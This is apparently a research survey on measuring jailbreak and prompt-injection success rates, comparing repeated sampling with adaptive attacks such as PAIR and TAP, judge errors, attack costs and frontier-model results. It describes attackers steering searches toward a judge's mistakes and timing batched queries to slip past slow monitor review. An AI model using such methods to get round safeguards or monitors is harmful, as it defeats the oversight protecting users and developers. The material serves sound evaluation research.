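Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests but drew 49 responses under every setting, to find out whether the settings themselves mattered. They could then compute two success rates for each setting, one for a single response and one for the best of 49.

On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR rose steadily with temperature. If the original GCG test used requests of similar difficulty, plain requests tried once would succeed less often than GCG, which had an ASR of 31%.

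The two rates can change separately because a higher temperature spreads the chance of success across more requests. Many requests that had often succeeded became less reliable, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Suppose one request falls from 100% to 98% and another rises from 0% to 2%. Their average stays the same, but over 49 attempts the first is still almost certain to succeed at least once, and the second has a 63% chance of doing so.

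The pattern was less clean on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

### Repeating the plain request

Many evaluations give a jailbreak dozens of attempts and compare it with a baseline of one plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one such study, which gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the study's baseline success rate was 31%. Its best method reached 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at temperature 2.0, 83% of the requests got at least one successful response.

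The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so they are not strictly comparable. Many of the 160 requests were also barely harmful. Of the ten about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules if the model had complied. The 83% is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the model is, but it is still the right kind of baseline for jailbreaks tested on those requests.

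*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 50 requests that were more plainly harmful and an ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful answers by any of three judging methods. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% according to a keyword check that looks only for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model with detailed criteria. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. Repetition alone drew harmful answers to a substantial share of the requests, but the measured share depended heavily on the judge.

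### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two estimands be worth comparing. The 89% and the 31% fail this condition, and larger samples would not help because the two experiments would still measure different quantities.

The second is measurement validity, which requires each measured rate to accurately estimate its estimand. The requests have to be harmful in the intended sense, and the judge has to apply the intended definition of success. A judge with equal accuracy on two models can still make one look safer. In one of their examples, half of the attacks on each model truly succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of real successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the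 expected ASR is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the expected ASR is 46%.

Errors can also differ between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Across three models, it had the highest success rate of eight attacks under the keyword check (96%) and the lowest under the language-model judge (2.7%). On one model, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English, and the keyword check counted them as successes because they contained no refusal.

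### Equal budgets, different estimands

The success rates of two searches can measure different things even when both searches use the same number of queries. With independent sampling, a success might mean that any of N draws works. With an adaptive search, it might mean that the prompt at any step works, or that the last one does.

Suppose an attacker has 30 queries per behavior. Without feedback, each query succeeds 3% of the time. With feedback, the chance rises evenly from 3% on the first query to 10% on the last.

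| What counts as a success | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The last response | 3% | 10% |
| Any of the 30 responses | 60% | 87% |

Feedback helps in both rows. But comparing the last response of the adaptive search with the best of 30 independent draws would give 10% against 60% and make feedback look very harmful. Comparing the best response of the adaptive search with a single independent draw would give 87% against 3% and greatly overstate the benefit of feedback.

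Both rules appear in papers on multi-turn attacks. *SEMA* (2026) judges only the response to the final message, while *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) counts a success as soon as any response crosses a threshold. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not compare published rates for such attacks, because the studies differ in their requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules.

The arrangement of queries can matter as much as their number. Nguyen and colleagues compared a fixed fictional template with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, both against Vicuna-7B. In the first test, the template got one response per request and succeeded on 32%, while the rewriting attack ran five streams of up to five rounds and succeeded on 64%. In the second test, each attack could use at most five responses, and the rewriting attack ran a single stream. The template succeeded on 66% and the rewriting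 attack on 16%.

This reversal doesn't show that sampling beats refinement, because the two attacks use different prompts and rewriting lost four of its five starting points along with most of its queries. A test that kept all five starting points and varied only the number of rounds would have been easier to interpret.

### Resampling as the control

An adaptive search gets more chances to succeed than a single attempt, and it can use earlier results to write later prompts. Resampling gives the extra chances without this feedback, so comparing adaptive search with resampling shows what the feedback adds.

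This control has two versions. The first repeats the plain request and shows how much the whole attack adds, including its wording. The second isolates adaptivity by keeping the attacker and its starting instructions but drawing fresh opening prompts instead of refined ones. The searches being compared need the same behaviors, target, decoding settings, number of responses, rule for counting successes and final judge. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest Best-of-N, which varies the request at random, as a tougher baseline than repetition.

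*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which an attacker model had ten turns to jailbreak a target and could see its own history. The researchers ran the attack 20 times on each of 100 requests. They used the share of first turns that succeeded to calculate how often at least one of ten independent first turns would succeed. In their initial experiments, the ten adaptive turns succeeded no more often than this estimate.

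They note that this does not contradict the results for PAIR, because Chao and colleagues never tested this baseline. The control also needed no extra queries, since every adaptive run begins with a first turn. However, about 20% of first turns succeeded, so refinement had little to add on many requests. The result might differ on a target where almost every opening prompt fails.

A matched test can also favor feedback. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same attacker and 120 queries per behavior in both conditions. The average success rate was 72.4% when the attacker learned between rounds and 55.9% when it did not, and the rate was also higher with learning under an independent judge.

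### How judge errors add up

If a judge wrongly flags each failed response with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false success in k failed attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^k

A 1% error rate gives a false success in 39.5% of runs with 50 attempts and in 63% of runs with 100. Even a 0.1% error rate gives a false success in about 8.6% of runs with 90 attempts, PAIR's default budget.

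Actual error rates can be much higher. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that its judge flagged 9.6% of the samples that people had rated harmless (15 of 157). At that rate, ten failed attempts would produce at least one false success 63% of the time.

The formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on every behavior. If the judge errs mostly on a few behaviors, extra attempts add fewer false successes than the formula predicts, just as they add fewer real successes when only a few behaviors are vulnerable.

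The judge's errors can matter most on the behaviors where real successes are rarest. When Biroli checked the 20 hardest requests in one test, almost all of the flagged jailbreaks were false, and they made up about 1.4% of the responses. At that rate, 100 responses would yield at least one false success for about three quarters of these requests. So the last part of a success curve, where only hard behaviors remain, may mostly reflect the judge's errors.

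When responses are sampled independently, the number of false successes depends on how many responses the judge scores, not on how they are batched. Judge errors therefore raise the measured ASR equally for batched and one-at-a-time sampling at a fixed budget. This no longer holds when the judge's scores influence the next prompts.

### Searches that follow the judge's mistakes

An adaptive attacker that receives the judge's scores may learn to elicit responses that the judge misclassifies. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 30% of long, off-topic answers and makes no other mistakes. If such answers are 3% of the responses to opening prompts, the overall error rate is 0.9%, and ten independent attempts give at least one false success 9% of the time. If the attacker then keeps refining whatever scored well until half the responses are long and off-topic, the error rate rises to 15%, and ten attempts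 give at least one false success 80% of the time. The adaptive search would appear much stronger even if the target never gave a harmful answer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* calls these two problems implicit and explicit judge hacking. Its example of the implicit kind is Best-of-N, where false successes accumulate simply because the attacker draws many responses. Its example of the explicit kind is REINFORCE-GCG, which uses a judge's scores during optimization. The paper lists PAIR among the attacks that get no feedback from a judge, but the standard version shows the attacker a score after every attempt, so PAIR belongs at least partly with the explicit kind.

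False successes alone do not prove that an attacker has learned to exploit the judge, because they could occur by chance with any attacker. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a system that trains an attacker against the safeguards of a financial-services model. The system's judge sometimes credited the attacker with breaking the intended rule when the response had not broken it.

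A tester could check whether a search is exploiting the judge's mistakes by having people review flagged responses from early and late rounds. If the share of false successes rises, the search is probably moving toward those mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that human ratings stayed flat during optimization, which is evidence against growing exploitation in those runs, although many of the flagged responses were false successes from the start.

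### A separate final judge

The usual remedy is to use one judge to guide the search and another to determine the reported result. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a fast scorer to steer the attack and determine when to stop. Five models from different developers then review every apparent success, and at least four must classify the response as harmful. An earlier panel had three judges, but one of them confirmed 99% to 100% of the cases it reviewed, so its vote added almost nothing.

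If two judges each have a 1% error rate and make independent mistakes, both will wrongly flag a given response 0.01% of the time. The chance of a false success in 100 attempts then falls from 63% to 1%. The benefit is smaller when the judges make the same mistakes. In Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues trained the scoring model and the judge in the same way on similar data, so the two probably shared many errors.

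*A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviors on which several judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Three of the judges correctly classified 51% to 59% of all samples, but only 17% to 30% of the samples that every other judge got wrong. These judges were specialized safety classifiers. A panel of 2026 models may do better, but people still need to check some of its verdicts.

A second judge can also make a search look weaker than it is. If a search stops after five queries on a false success that the final judge rejects, the behavior counts as a failure even though most of the budget is unused. Large batches reduce this problem because the final judge can check the other responses in the batch. A sequential search should resume after each rejection until it has used its full budget.

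### When a comparable rate is unnecessary

Many red teams only want to know whether a harmful behavior is possible, and Chouldechova and colleagues exclude this kind of red teaming from their criticism. One confirmed jailbreak proves that the behavior is possible, whether the attacker found it on the first query or the ten-thousandth. These teams can therefore use any mix of batches and refinement, as long as someone verifies the result.

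Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, go further and argue that a defense should face the strongest attacker possible, without an artificial limit on computation. They broke 12 published defenses, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Their attacks used far more effort than the original tests, but this is not a flaw because they wanted to know whether the defenses work, not how hard they are to break. They warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable between defenses, and they checked all the attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring.

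The maximum over many attempts is the right quantity to measure for a worst-case attacker. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommended pooling attacks example by example for image classifiers and other models, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the same advice. If ten attacks each break a different tenth of the behaviors, each has a success rate of 10%, but an attacker who can try all ten breaks every behavior.

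Goodfellow points out that the pooled rate is a lower bound on the true worst case, since an untried attack might break more. For jailbreaks, this holds only if every recorded success is real, because pooling also collects each attack's false successes and can overstate the worst case unless someone checks them. A pooled rate also doesn't separate the attacks' contributions, so it can't show whether sequential refinement found anything that the same number of independent queries would have missed.

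## Measuring attack cost in queries, steps, computation and time

A batched search usually sends more queries than a sequential one but takes fewer rounds, so which is more efficient depends on what the tester counts. In 2026, several teams measured similar attacks by computation, calls to the target or steps, and the choice of unit can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure computation in floating-point operations. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL operations. They add up the operations for every model an attack uses, including the judge and any attacker model, and plot a risk-compute curve. Each point on the curve shows the success rate within a given number of steps against the average computation used by then. An attack uses no more computation after its first success.

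Two numbers summarize the curve. Compute to 50% risk is the average computation at the lowest limit where at least half the attacks succeed, and it is infinite if the curve never gets that high. Average efficiency is meant to measure an attack's success per unit of computation. The published formula divides the area under the curve by the largest amount of computation, which would give an average success rate. But the results are in success per trillion operations (TFLOP), so the actual calculation must divide by computation again.

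The table compares a single ten-step stream of PAIR with JailBroken's independent random templates on HarmBench. It lists the three of nine models on which PAIR had the higher attack success rate (ASR). Tulu 3 8B DPO is an intermediate version of Tulu 3, trained on comparisons between better and worse answers.

| Target | ASR, PAIR | ASR, templates | TFLOPs to 50%, PAIR | TFLOPs to 50%, templates | Efficiency, PAIR | Efficiency, templates |
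|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 75% | 67% | 79.9 | 40.9 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 94% | 38.9 | 22.8 | 13.6 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98% | 86% | 31.3 | 21.2 | 16.6 | 22.1 |

(Efficiency is in thousandths of a success per TFLOP.)

On all nine models, the templates reached 50% with less computation, partly because every PAIR refinement needs a call to a second model. But the 50% threshold favors attacks that succeed quickly on easy behaviors. With a 70% threshold, PAIR would beat the templates on Tulu 3 8B DPO, because the templates did not reach 70% in ten steps.

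PAIR's higher ASR is also less certain than it looks. The judge received the attacker's rewritten prompt instead of the original request, so it could not detect when the attacker had changed the topic to something harmless. In the paper's example of a PAIR success, the attacker had turned a request about piracy into one about sharing open-source software.

The judge also accounts for much of the computation. On the smallest target, which has 0.5 billion parameters, the templates needed 8.2 TFLOPs to reach 50%, but that model uses only about 0.3 TFLOPs to generate one answer. Most of the rest must have gone to the judge, which has eight billion parameters. Attackers who read the answers themselves would avoid that computation.

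A tester could send all ten templates in one round, since none depends on an earlier answer. That would increase the average computation, because no attack could stop early, and the curve would not show the shorter wait. Ehghaghi and colleagues list latency and parallelizability among the constraints that operation counts may not reflect. Their unit best suits someone who runs every model on their own hardware and wants to limit how much they use it.

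### Calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target model because every attack needs them and anyone can observe them, even on a commercial model whose size is secret. Each response counts as one call, even when several arrive in one batch. Calls to the attacker model are recorded separately.

Even when only target calls are counted, the ranking of attacks can depend on how many are allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% to 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% to 96.0%). On GPT-5, with a limit of 20 calls, TAP succeeded on 50% of behaviors and Best-of-N on 7%, but TAP also made about 45 attacker calls per behavior, while Best-of-N made none.

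Their own attack, ReCode, succeeded on 85% of behaviors against GPT-5 within the same limit of 20 calls. It rewrites the request once for each call and, as described, does not use the target's earlier answers. It averaged 7.19 calls per behavior, made one at a time. A tester could send all 20 at once, which would take 2.8 times as many calls but one round instead of about seven.

Papers also differ in what they count as a query. Kulshreshtha and colleagues include attacker calls in their averages of 35.3 queries per success for PAIR and 26.4 for TAP. *NEXUS* (2025), which describes a multi-turn attack, calculates queries as the number of turns multiplied by one plus the number of rewrites. Neither paper's query count is comparable with a count of target responses.

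### A penalty for repeated calls

Each call to a deployed model gives the provider another chance to detect the attack and intervene. For this reason, Menon and Cheng propose a step-discounted ASR in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. Each behavior gets the score

max(0, S − c · (K/N)²)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of steps after the first, N is the maximum for K, and c is the weight of the penalty. The discounted ASR is the average score. With their choice of c = 0.2, a success on the first step scores 1, one halfway to the limit scores 0.95, and one at the limit scores 0.8.

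The attacks tested were GCG, PAIR and PAP. PAP rewrites the request once in a persuasive style. The arrows show the change from ordinary to discounted attack success rate on JailbreakBench.

| Target | GCG, 250 steps | PAIR, 20 steps | PAP, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% → 45.3% | 17.0% → 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% → 39.0% | 31.0% → 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% → 45.1% | 60.0% → 48.0% | 60.8% |

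The discount widened the gap between PAIR and PAP on Zephyr from almost zero to nearly 13 points. But all three PAIR scores fell by exactly a fifth, so every success received the full penalty. Menon and Cheng report that PAIR used all 20 iterations in these runs, so its discount doesn't show how early PAIR found a jailbreak.

The reason for penalizing steps doesn't fit GCG well, because the attacker runs GCG on a private copy of the model, which no provider monitors. Only the finished prompt has to reach a deployed system, yet the score penalizes up to 249 steps that came before it.

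Menon and Cheng chose the squared term and the weight of 0.2 without measuring detection. If a monitor caught each call with a fixed probability d, an attack would survive K further calls with probability (1 − d)^K. That probability drops fastest over the first few calls, where the squared penalty is almost flat. Dividing by N also makes the score depend on the call limit. A success on the 20th call scores 0.80 if the limit is 20 calls and 0.999 if it is 250, although the provider has seen 20 calls in both cases.

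The formula doesn't distinguish calls sent together from calls sent in sequence. If it includes every call, a batch that uses the whole budget gets the full penalty even when its first prompt works. This way of counting is appropriate for an attacker on a closely watched service, where a monitor can intervene between any two calls.

### Large and small budgets for multi-turn attacks

In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks under two budgets. The abundant budget allowed 50 exchanges with the target and gave each attack roughly the retries and restarts of its original design. The limited budget allowed 10 exchanges and no restarts. The table shows success rates averaged over GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, first as scored by each attack's own judge, then counting only successes that three judges confirmed.

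| Attack | Own judge, abundant | Own judge, limited | Three judges, abundant | Three judges, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

When each attack was scored by its own judge, ActorBreaker lost the most on the limited budget (29 points), followed by X-Teaming (23) and Chain of Attack (20), while Crescendo hardly changed. When three judges were used, X-Teaming led on the abundant budget and Crescendo led narrowly on the limited one. The choice of judge mattered even more for Foot-in-the-Door, which fell from second place to last on the abundant budget.

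The limited budget also cut retries and strategies, so these losses don't show the effect of the number of exchanges alone. X-Teaming went from ten strategies to one, and ActorBreaker went from five starting points to one.

Restarts are also the easiest part of such an attack to run in parallel. X-Teaming plans its strategies in advance, so a tester could hold five ten-exchange conversations at the same time. This would use 50 exchanges but take no more rounds than a single conversation. The two attacks that lost the most when the tester counted exchanges could therefore recover much of that loss if the tester counted rounds instead.

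### Variants and coverage

The cost of an attack also depends on how many versions of it the tester tries. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose two measures for this. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best version is from the average one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all versions do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of behaviors on which at least one version succeeds.

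They ran PAIR with three starting templates and one, two or three steps, always in a single stream, on 100 HarmBench behaviors.

| | Mistral 7B, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Qwen3 0.6B, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best template | 24% | 47% | 69% | 35% | 61% | 75% |
| Average template | 20% | 40% | 59% | 31% | 57% | 67% |
| At least one template | 48% | 75% | 88% | 66% | 88% | 93% |

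The VSM depends heavily on which versions the tester includes. Over all nine versions, it was 0.425 on Mistral and 0.312 on Qwen3. Among the three-step versions alone, it was only about 0.14 and 0.11. Few testers would choose the shorter runs if they could run three steps.

The gap was much larger for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a made-up code. On Mistral, the best of 36 versions succeeded on 81% of behaviors and the average version on 16%, which gives a VSM of 0.80. For every behavior, at least one version succeeded.

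Neither measure accounts for the queries, steps, computation or time an attack uses. Full coverage in the bijection test took up to 36 queries per behavior, while the best version used one. Union Coverage suits a defender who wants to know which behaviors are exposed to an attacker willing to try every version.

The PAIR results also allow a comparison at three queries per behavior. One query with each template succeeded on 48% of behaviors on Mistral and 66% on Qwen3, while three steps with an average template succeeded on 59% and 67%. For the same number of queries, taking three steps therefore worked better on Mistral and about equally well on Qwen3. But the three single queries can be sent at the same time, so on Qwen3 they would reach almost the same success rate in one round instead of three.

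The Mistral figures also suggest that feedback helped. With an average template, the first step succeeded on 20% of behaviors, the second on 25% of those that remained, and the third on 32% of those still left. Repeated sampling alone would make this rate fall as the easy behaviors drop out. These rates assume that each longer run continues a shorter one, which is likely because the three-step runs succeeded on every behavior that the shorter runs did. On Qwen3, the rate rose from 31% to 37% and then fell to 23%.

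### Rounds and elapsed time

Operation counts, call counts and the step discount don't measure how many times the attacker has to wait for results. In tests by He and colleagues, PAIR sent one prompt at a time and Best-of-N sent batches of ten. Against GPT-4o, with a limit of 100 calls, PAIR succeeded on 78.5% of behaviors with an average of 29 calls, while Best-of-N succeeded on 54.5% with an average of 64. PAIR used fewer calls but had to wait about 29 times, compared with about seven for Best-of-N.

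Some parts of a search can't run in parallel. *CART* (2026) describes an adaptive red-teaming system in which each round uses evidence from the one before, and warns that running the rounds of one search in parallel would weaken this feedback. Searches with different targets, configurations or random seeds can still run in parallel.

Rounds can also take very different amounts of time. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that operate computers, counts attempts until the first success. One of the two attacks it compares this way makes a series of model calls before each attempt, so an equal number of attempts does not mean equal effort.

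Elapsed time avoids this problem but depends on hardware and on how the tester schedules the work. In *SoK* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreak attacks and defenses, PAIR used more tokens per attack on Llama 3 8B than Best-of-N (74,000 against 29,000) but took less time (112 seconds against 127). The benchmark adds up the time of every round, so a Best-of-N attack that sent all its queries at once could have finished much sooner. In the *NEXUS* tests, ActorAttack made more queries than Crescendo (32 against 29) but took less time (45 seconds against 65).

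A longer run does not always find more attacks. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), which tested an automated search for weaknesses in AI agents, set its budget in seconds. Limits of 20, 60 and 150 seconds produced zero, zero and one findings, and the one finding was not a verified attack.

Training time before the attack begins can be easy to overlook. *TROJail* (2025) trains an attacker model for about 1,500 minutes on four GPUs, after which each attack takes 6.54 queries on average. The training adds 7.5 minutes per behavior when spread over 200 behaviors, but nine seconds when spread over 10,000.

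Finding an attack can also take much more effort than repeating it. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) measures how many of the last messages in a successful conversation are enough to reproduce the result in a new one, but the attacker may have needed the earlier messages to discover the later ones. The effort of discovery matters to a red team, while a provider worried about people sharing a known attack cares more about how easily it can be repeated.

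### One attack on three schedules

Suppose a PAIR-like attack has a budget of 90 queries. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports about 50 seconds for each call to a local attacker model and ten seconds for each call to a commercial one. If the target and judge are both commercial models, one round takes about 70 seconds, provided all the calls at each stage can run in parallel. The paper prices Qwen2.5-Max at $6.40 per million output tokens, so a 1,000-token answer from that target costs 0.64 cents.

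The table also assumes that a monitor flags each query independently with probability 1%. The hypothetical rate limit allows bursts of ten target queries per minute. All three schedules use equally good prompts, to separate accounting from learning.

| | 90 rounds of 1 | 3 rounds of 30 | 1 round of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time if all fail, no rate limit | 105 min | 3.5 min | 1.2 min |
| Time if all fail, with rate limit | 105 min | 9.5 min | 9.2 min |
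| Price if all fail | 58 cents | 58 cents | 58 cents |
| Chance of a flag if all fail | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Queries if the 20th prompt works | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Price if the 20th prompt works | 13 cents | 19 cents | 58 cents |
| Chance of a flag if the 20th prompt works | 18% | 26% | 60% |

For a developer who needs an answer about one behavior today, the single batch can save over an hour and a half and costs at most about 57 cents more. Three rounds take only about two minutes longer than the single batch and let the attacker learn from its results twice. An academic group with little money and no deadline might prefer to send one query at a time.

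The rate limit removes most of the advantage of the largest batch. The tester has to spread the 90 queries over several minutes and can use the early answers while waiting. Nine rounds of ten would take 10.5 minutes, 1.3 minutes more than the single batch, and would give the tester eight chances to learn from the results.

A rate limit can make sequential search the fastest option when there are many behaviors to test. Suppose a tester has 200 behaviors, the 20th prompt works on each, and the limit is ten queries per minute. Testing the behaviors in parallel, with one query at a time for each, takes 4,000 queries and 6.7 hours. Batches of 30 take 6,000 queries and ten hours, and batches of 90 take 18,000 queries and 30 hours. The test always runs at the rate limit, so every query sent after a success delays the remaining work.

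The effect of monitoring depends on how quickly the provider acts. If a flag blocks the account immediately, the number of queries sent before the first success matters most, and small rounds expose the attacker less. If a person reviews flags ten minutes later, the two batched schedules have already finished, while the sequential search still has most of its queries to send. A provider that relies on slow review may stop a sequential search but miss a batched one, unless it also limits bursts of requests.

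## Success rates after many attempts in tests of frontier models

The strongest models of 2026 resist most automated attacks. A low published success rate may mean that a model is robust, or only that the attacker had few attempts and no feedback.

### Four kinds of attack on three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Open-weight models with their refusals removed wrote the attacks. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it. The tested models ran without the filters and monitoring that a deployed product may add.

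PAIR and TAP adapt their prompts to the target's answers. PAP rewrites each request once to make it more persuasive, without adapting to the answers. H4RM3L applies six fixed transformations, such as encodings and role-play framings, to each request and sends each version once.

PAIR ran eight streams of up to 12 steps each, for a limit of 96 queries. TAP had a branching factor of 3, a width of 4 and a depth of 3, so its layers could hold 3, 9 and 12 prompts, for a limit of 24 queries.

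| Attack | Maximum queries | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 96 | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| TAP | 24 | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 1 | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L | 1 per version | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The PAIR figures cover only 38 of the test set's 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5. In the four harm categories that PAIR completed against Fable 5, it found 158 jailbreaks, compared with 121 for TAP, but PAIR had four times TAP's query limit.

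Franco concludes that adaptive, iterative attacks account for most of the remaining jailbreaks. PAIR and TAP together found 76% of the confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 92% on Fable 5. The split was much closer on Fable 5.1, where TAP found 685 and PAP found 597.

### The same attacks at equal budgets

The adaptive attacks also had far more queries, but the published rates show that this does not explain their lead over the fixed transformations. Sending 24 transformed versions of each request, each succeeding at the observed average rate, would break at most 4.1% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.9% on Fable 5, even if no two versions succeeded on the same request. TAP had a higher success rate on both models with no more than 24 queries.

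The comparison with PAP is less clear because Franco ran it only once per request. To match TAP on Fable 5.1, further rewrites would have to succeed on 1.2% of the requests where the first one failed. PAP would probably manage this, since the attacker could send 23 more rewrites before reaching TAP's limit. It would have to succeed on 5.7% of the remaining requests on Opus 4.8 and 4.6% on Fable 5, and there isn't enough data to tell whether it would.

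Feedback also contributed less to TAP's successes than the method's label suggests. In Franco's breakdown by step, 247 of 477 successes on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1 came at the first step, though these totals don't quite match the confirmed counts. In standard TAP, the attacker writes its first prompts before seeing any answer from the target, so roughly half of the successes involved no adaptation to it.

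If the same shares apply to the confirmed jailbreaks, TAP's first layer broke about 2.6% of requests on Fable 5 with up to three queries per request. Three PAP rewrites at the observed rate would break at most 1.3%, so TAP's opening prompts worked better on that model even without feedback. On Fable 5.1, TAP's first layer broke about 4.8% of requests, less than PAP did with one query.

PAIR may have been stronger than its figures suggest. It stops a search when its scorer reports a success, but on Opus 4.8 the judge panel confirmed only 15.5% of those successes. That implies the panel rejected about 1,800 of them, in more than 40% of PAIR's searches. Many of these searches probably ended with most of their queries unused.

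The models also differed in how often they answered. Across the TAP and PAP runs, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Counting only those attempts, TAP's success rates were much closer together, at 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. PAP's rates remained far apart, at 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. Franco therefore attributes much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP to its empty responses. Empty responses still protect a model, however, and they give an adaptive attacker nothing to learn from.

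Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacker, so part of the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may come from better attack prompts.

### What developers report after k attempts

Developers often report success rates after k attempts for prompt injection, a problem related to jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or other content that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction.

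Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The benchmark builds on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Human participants looked for attacks on frontier models, and the benchmark kept those that transferred well between models. They could adapt their attacks during the competition, but the benchmark reuses a fixed set.

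Opus 5 followed the hidden instruction in 0.2% of single attempts, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the Claude models without additional safeguards and tested the others through their public interfaces, which may have had additional safeguards. Anthropic also warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable, because participants had attacked that model directly in the competition. The benchmark's description does not specify whether the 15 attempts are all different attacks or can include repeats.

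Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. Prompt injection results don't show how well a model resists jailbreaks, though. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, the model refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The rate without safeguards is 14 times the model's one-attempt rate on the fixed set. The tasks also differ, so adaptation may explain only part of the gap.

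Some published success rates come from tests that allow many attempts but measure the share of individual attempts that succeed. Anthropic gave an internal adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards, compared with 8.0% against the model alone. With the safeguards, the share of environments where at least one attack succeeded would be 76% if every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, but 1.4% if all the successes fell in a few environments where every attack worked.

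OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says Astra resists jailbreaks better over longer interactions too, based on offline tests and on internal and external attacks. A refusal rate per request can't be converted into a success rate after k attempts without knowing whether repeated attempts on the same request tend to fail together.

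### Comparing the results with independent attempts

If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance p of success, the rate after k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table applies this formula to six published results. The last column converts each result into the number of independent attempts that would produce it:

log(1 − ASR@k) / log(1 − ASR@1)

| Model and test | ASR@1 | k | Reported ASR@k | Formula | Equivalent independent attempts |
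|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 8.5 |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 21 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% | 8 |
| Opus 4.8, fixed set | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% | 11 |
| Opus 5, fixed set | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 10 |
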